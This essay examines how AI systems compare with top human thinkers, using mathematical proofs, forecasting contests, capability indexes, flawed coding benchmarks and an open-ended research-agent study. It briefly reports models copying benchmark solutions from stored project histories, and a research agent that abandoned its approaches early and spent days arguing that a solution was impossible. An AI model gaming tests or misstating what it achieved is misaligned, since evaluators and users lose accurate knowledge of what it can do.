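The cheapest successful attempts, one for each solved problem, cost about $1,600 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and nearly all of that was spent on failures. A mathematician who could tell beforehand which problems Astra could solve would have saved most of the money, and this kind of judgement is a large part of research.

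The same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% here in the same month. Open problems are presumably harder, but the format also makes a difference. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, its proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Mathlib, so the Lean version had to include a full proof of that theorem. Astra may have had good ideas for some of the other problems but been unable to formalise them for $300.

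Astra solved problems that no mathematician had solved, which is a higher standard than beating an individual. This doesn't show that Astra is better than mathematicians at problems of this kind, because they too leave most of them unsolved for years. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone. Many of these solutions came in one large release from OpenAI.

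### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had made its most ambitious claim on 8 September, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop an infinite value after a finite time. This question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. OpenAI said it had proved that such a breakdown can happen in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか*, a Japanese magazine article, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says they needed 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and check it.

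People had done much of the groundwork. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium Problem to be the next one solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had posted related results on the same day as OpenAI, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is true, the proof is much weaker evidence that AI can outdo mathematicians by itself.

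Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. Buckmaster had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for understanding complicated flows, such as turbulence, but a proof that people can't follow doesn't provide them.

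Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with its Lean code and found that the two differ. At one point the paper claims to control a quantity with four extra derivatives (rates of change) of the input, but the code uses five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

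Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this result is about all possible texts, a specialist can still compare one paper with one program, as these researchers did. But it means that a successful Lean run can't replace that comparison.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made notable progress on about 9% of the problems. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium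 service. A spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one instruction to one agent, though some needed several attempts.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems, and a solution to an algebra question from the 1940s. Zvi Mowshowitz counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, though any such ranking depends on who draws it up.

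OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more, some because of faulty proofs or hypotheses. These 17 make up 2.4% of the total, but experts had hardly begun to read the rest, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

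About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release agreed that it includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but didn't endorse the findings.

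Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose essay appeared in Portuguese in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, describes a senior colleague who found one manuscript so incomprehensible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Lee also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled one major result a hallucination, but this is weak evidence because that model is older than the one that produced the proof.

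Some researchers are already using results they can't explain. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, had let him avoid several technical complications. But nobody had verified the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

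On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. It released its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and its disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms. It also said it had proved part of the Millennium Problem on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other specialists have no more reason to accept this claim than any other unpublished one until they can read the proof.

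### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest confirmed result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It gives the location of the zeros of a certain function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

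A day later, the two groups of volunteers and developers behind Lean and its library certified the proof. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
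3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some by other developers and in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks rule out the mistake in the example about even numbers. They are persuasive because Alpöge didn't have to write the statement himself. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, reports that Sutherland separately confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

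The Clay Mathematics Institute normally considers awarding a prize only when a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize money. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford. He was delighted that the problem had been solved, found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

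This result meets the highest yardstick, because generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, but a human and an AI produced it together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me", and admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. Claude therefore seems to have surpassed a very good mathematician at carrying out the proof, after he pointed it to a promising idea.

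### Solving problems and choosing them

Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. In her view, mathematicians have always done more than prove results. They also build structures, try to understand them, and need to know why something is true. Her first point doesn't count against the AI, since human mathematicians also rely on their predecessors. Her second is more serious, because none of these tests measured the ability to build structures or understand why results are true.

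Twenty-five Fields medallists made a related complaint on 11 September, saying that AI companies harm mathematics and its community when they solve problems as benchmarks, Toyo Keizai reports. A proof that passes checking is enough for a company that wants to demonstrate its model's ability, but mathematicians often care about a famous problem because they expect to develop new methods while solving it. For example, Pasten thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people understood could complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to his Scientific American interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A proof that people didn't understand would at least show that the dictionary exists.

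Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof, and Alpöge intends to write a readable version. The gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution may therefore narrow, with or without AI's help. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic from the start, saying that the publication of the 722 manuscripts began a new era. He ranks them above the Navier–Stokes proof.

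People posed all the famous problems on this list, but the model itself may have posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release. Several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, AI is already choosing some of its own problems, though to pass the Birch Test it would also have to choose ones that mathematicians find worth working on.

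Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The list would show where people are still ahead and help mathematicians see whether the failures have something in common, such as a need for new theory.

### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives some of the questions, including whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost. The organisers scored entrants on the gap between forecast and outcome.

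A common rule of this kind is the Brier score, which squares the gap, so lower is better. We count an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.81. The bolder forecaster gains a little when right and loses a lot when wrong. For events that really have a 70% chance, the average scores are

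$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$$

so the forecaster who gives the true probability does better in the long run.

Luck can hide the difference in the short run. After 25 such independent events, the overconfident forecaster would still have the better score about 9% of the time and tie another 10%. The leaders of a strong tournament are probably much closer in skill than these two, and a ranking doesn't show the winner's margin. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition results and doesn't treat them as proof that AI has caught up. The case is somewhat stronger, though, because AIs took three of the top five places and Preseen's system had come third in the spring.

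The Cup shows that an AI can beat every human who entered one tournament. Two other comparisons use a stricter standard, forecasters with strong records. In February 2026 Metaculus reported that its Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Parity here means that the Institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so either could be slightly better. AI has therefore probably matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but there is little evidence that it has passed them.

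Some companies cite trading profits instead. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. This is an outlier, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and we hear about winners more often than about people whose AI lost money. FutureSearch has gained a more modest 6% on $100,000 since June.

### How the AI forecasters work

The winning systems are mostly ordinary LLMs with added software that guides them through a long research process. The blog Astral Codex Ten tested FutureSearch's system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* by asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing, among other reasons, the hundreds of viruses involved and the lack of good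 national statistics.

Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and the range of sources a system can read. Telling the Future says that an LLM can do a week's research in half an hour, and that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Developers can also have a system forecast past events using only the information available before they happened, then adjust its instructions and try again. People can't repeat a forecast this way because they remember the outcome.

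This advantage may shrink on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. In Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believe it has improved but is still behind top superforecasters.

Causal questions are harder still. Suppose voters turn to the opposition whenever the economy is weakening. An opposition victory would then be evidence that a recession is more likely, even if the opposition's policies do nothing to cause one. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would cause, but a Brier score can't measure this because no one can observe what would have happened under the alternative.

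## What benchmark scores say about real intellectual ability

A proof or a tournament win shows that an AI is good at mathematics or forecasting. Researchers estimate its overall ability by combining its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, uses 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, according to its *Overview*. Scores on the index have risen quickly, but they can't show how close AI is to the best human thinkers.

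### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability (its value on the index), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores rise around that point. The curve is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle.

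The table compares an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a real one, the machine-learning test WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score with slope 0.2 | Score with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 69% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 83% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 92% |

Each row adds ten points of ability. If the invented benchmark has 50 questions, improving from 10 to 20 points above its difficulty adds about five right answers, and improving from 20 to 30 adds less than one. A couple of mistakes in the answer key would hide that last gain. Differences in ability are also hard to see at the bottom of the curve, where a weak model and a very weak one both score close to zero.

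Epoch AI gets around this by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that took both. Suppose model A scores 50% on a medium benchmark with a slope of 0.2, and model B scores 88% on it. B is then ten points more able than A, and B's results on a harder benchmark help place that benchmark on the scale, even if A never took it. The method estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

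The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. Scores rose about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and have risen about 16 points a year since.

The formula converts the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra into expected benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, Astra should score 77% if GPT-5 scores 10%, and 97% if GPT-5 scores 50%. If GPT-5 already scores 98.2%, Astra should score less than two percentage points higher. The press can therefore report the same improvement as a huge leap on one test and almost no progress on another.

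### Why the index has no mark for the best humans

Epoch AI's chart has no line marking the level of the best human thinkers, and its data would not support one. The index uses only the scores of AI models, and few benchmarks come with good human results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that "superhuman" performance on a benchmark may only mean that AI beats the average person.

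The main obstacle is that leading thinkers are specialists, and more human data would not change that. Suppose a great physicist takes two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. She scores 98% in physics, which implies an ability of about 170, and 12% in biology, which implies 140. A single value of 155 would be too low for her physics and too high for her biology, and would place her well below Astra. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised AI models may also get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

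Humans and models also struggle with different tasks. Most adults can work out the rules of a simple visual puzzle but can't answer graduate-level chemistry questions. Many language models have had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so ranking them above or below most adults on a single scale would be wrong for one of the two tasks.

Finally, like g, the index can only reflect abilities that the tests measure, and these may not include having new philosophical ideas.

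### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number summarizing their results can be useful. Epoch AI measured the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

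*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variation in their scores to one factor. Krakauer, who calculated a general factor for language models, found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight older benchmarks, but almost none (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

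As with Krakauer's factor, some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two benchmarks each rank six models, three from 2023 and three from 2025. Both put all the newer models above all the older ones, but within each year their rankings are exactly opposite:

| | 2023 A | 2023 B | 2023 C | 2025 A | 2025 B | 2025 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 6th | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
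| Second benchmark | 4th | 5th | 6th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The rank correlation is still 0.54, even though the benchmarks rank models of the same age as differently as possible. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizon as a real example, since its results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank similarly on nearly any test.

Size has a similar effect. Kearns studied results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in the scores seemed mostly to reflect model size. Larger models do better on most tests, much as older children have both bigger feet and bigger vocabularies. His statistical model, which separates size from ability, fitted the data better and more accurately predicted scores on benchmarks outside that data.

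None of this rules out a real general ability, because a larger or newer model may be better at everything for the same underlying reason. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

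The evidence for the contingent world is modest. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in which some models were unusually good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't fully extend to mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly noticed that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

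*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite view. Models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematical word problems, but the rankings largely agreed once the researchers gave every model the same preparation for the type of task. Some apparent differences in ability evidently come from how much practice models have had. But both sets test nearly the same skill, so the result doesn't show that skill in mathematics carries over to unrelated work.

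In a deep world, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would make it a better philosopher as a by-product. In a contingent world, developers would have to train models in philosophy directly, without an answer key. To tell which world we are in, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have practised and seeing whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have practised.

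### Faulty questions in coding tests

Faults in individual benchmarks carry over into a score that combines them. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model must change a program so that it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after people had reviewed the problems, and AI companies came to report their scores on it with almost every new model.

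In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the benchmark's problems come from public projects, so models increasingly see them and their solutions during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct programs.

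That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. The best models' scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. Progress may therefore have seemed to slow because the models were nearing a limit created by the test's own errors. A score well above 84% would have been suspicious, because the model would probably have had to remember the expected answers.

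OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Because broken tasks make models look worse than they are and copying makes them look better, it is uncertain whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

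OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in explaining away their failures. Its audits are still fairly credible because it had promoted both benchmarks itself, and because the copying that Artificial Analysis found doesn't make the models look good.

### One model, one test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. Human players have solved every game, though any one player may have failed some of them. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

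ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories into summaries. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even at its lowest reasoning setting. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

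At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 98.6% in the other. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, 0.21, changing the harness would look like a gain of about 18 points on Epoch AI's scale, as large as the whole rise from GPT-5 to Astra.

OpenAI had argued for the more helpful settings before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. OpenAI uses both settings in training and in its products.

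ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they suit different comparisons. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so it is better for ranking them. The other seems better for comparing Astra with people, who remember their plan between key presses. A score from one harness can't be meaningfully compared with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

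In the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level. They came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. Astra has therefore beaten typical successful players, but nobody has published a comparison with the best ones. Counting actions also leaves out everything Astra learned before it saw the game, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would take into account. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

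### Tasks too long to measure

Many forecasts of general AI rely on METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, a more intuitive unit than Epoch AI's points. METR estimates it with another S-shaped curve, on which a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only about three hours, so a horizon in hours means little without the success rate.

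Extrapolating from the index puts Astra's time horizon at about 38 hours, but METR's tasks can't confirm a figure that far beyond 16 hours, and the relationship between index scores and time horizons may not continue. Ho and colleagues found that a model's general ability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (measured on a logarithmic scale), and Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Seventeen points would be 3.4 doublings, starting from the 214 minutes that METR gave for GPT-5.

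Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the trend to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. To test this directly, METR would have to set tasks that take skilled people months, and pay enough of them to find out how long each task takes. Unlike a one-hour task, a task of that length also usually involves deciding what to work on, which is hard to score automatically.

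### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A benchmark can have correct answers and fair conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined how 445 benchmarks from leading conferences dealt with construct validity.

- 78.2% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
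- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

One of their examples is the American mathematics examination that DeepSeek-AI used. Students sit it without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle large numbers.

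This review justifies scepticism towards anyone who concludes from a 90% score on a reasoning benchmark that an AI reasons better than people. But *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding from it that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. A test may be valid even if the article describing it gives no evidence of validity. The review also includes no articles from after 2024, and its experts agreed only moderately when two of them rated the same article.

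The usual checks of whether a test measures an ability, set out in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), would provide stronger evidence. A test should cover the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to score. It should also predict some independent sign of the ability, and agree more with tests of related abilities than with tests of unrelated ones. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that researchers need a theory of how abilities are connected before such comparisons mean much.

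It is hard to show that a benchmark measures philosophical ability. A theory of that ability might predict that high scorers also answer new objections well, notice flaws in their own arguments, and write papers that specialists use. If high-scoring models could do none of these things, the benchmark would be measuring something else, perhaps knowledge of what philosophers have written. Researchers have hardly begun to check existing tests this way.

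### Research questions without an answer key

The simplest check is to give a model real intellectual work and ask experts to judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this with two questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The answers weren't on the web, so the AI couldn't look them up.

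An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It got $3,000 for its own computation, additional computing power for experiments, and free use of the internet. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the two results as referees would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on matters such as a bug in the agent software. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

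Both agents struggled when those ideas failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the human authors called this inference "a huge leap". Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

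The agents' built-in AI reviewer repeatedly did not recommend acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible opportunity in this, because a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward that training for research has lacked. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

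The experiment is small, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, though this time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

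A more serious omission is that no human team attempted the same questions in the same six days. Good researchers from outside might have failed as well. The study therefore shows that these agents fell short of a publishable paper, but not how far they were behind people working under the same conditions. Unlike the benchmarks, it also shows that models that could do every technical step lacked the judgement to see that the result wasn't worth much. That judgement is a large part of what makes someone a leading thinker.

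Other AI-written papers have done better with referees. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that passed review at a conference workshop in 2025 and another, written with human help, that a major language conference accepted. But referees at NeurIPS are inconsistent. When the organisers had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes.

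### How quickly the gaps close

Any list of things AI can't do will probably soon be out of date. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, scores went from about 5% to saturation in 14 months.

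The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. The team had made two trial runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, but the papers were so much worse that the team didn't send them to the human authors. Turning the reasoning up improved the writing and the use of the literature, but the main failures remained. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected one fault by finding a real dataset where Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The team plans to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5.

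These cases suggest that the two rejections may not be a permanent limit. But the gaps that closed fastest were on tests that a computer can score, as Wei's rule about easy checking would predict, and judgement about research is much harder to check. A better guide would be how quickly AI improves on work that experts have to grade, but for open-ended research the only careful measurement so far is from the summer of 2026. Repeating it with the same grading and a stronger model would show more about the speed of progress than another saturated benchmark.

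### What the scores are good for

Benchmark scores are most reliable for ranking models. If two models take the same tests in the same harness and one is 17 points ahead on the index, it is almost certainly better at the kind of work the tests cover. A lead of a point or two is weaker evidence. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model's value, and when two intervals largely overlap, the order could easily be reversed. The separate test scores are also useful to someone with a particular job in mind, since the best model overall may not be the best at that job.

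Scores are also fairly good for tracking how fast AI improves. Because the index links old benchmarks to new ones, researchers can use it to track AI over years in which every test went from too hard to too easy. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the tenth was only four or five months behind the first. Such estimates can show whether progress on the tested tasks has sped up or slowed down, but not when AI will reach a level that nobody has marked on the scale.

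Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how AI compares with leading thinkers unless those thinkers have done the same tasks. To make that comparison, researchers could adapt Kirgis and colleagues' method by giving leading thinkers and an AI the same unpublished question, deadline and budget, and not telling the graders who wrote each paper.

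## Whether AI needs a new paradigm, and how long one would take

Some researchers think LLMs will never reach general intelligence, however fast their benchmark scores rise, and that AI needs a new paradigm, as different from LLMs as LLMs are from earlier methods. People often conclude that general AI must be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if LLMs are a dead end, their replacement could arrive within a few years.

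### How much would have to change

Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a very distant one with other kinds of neural network. If LLMs can't become AGI, the question is how far back developers would have to go before branching off in another direction. His list of landmarks begins with the first neural networks in the 1950s and continues with the five in this table. The last three columns apply his forecasting method to each of the five.

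| Landmark | What it added | Years before 2026 | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
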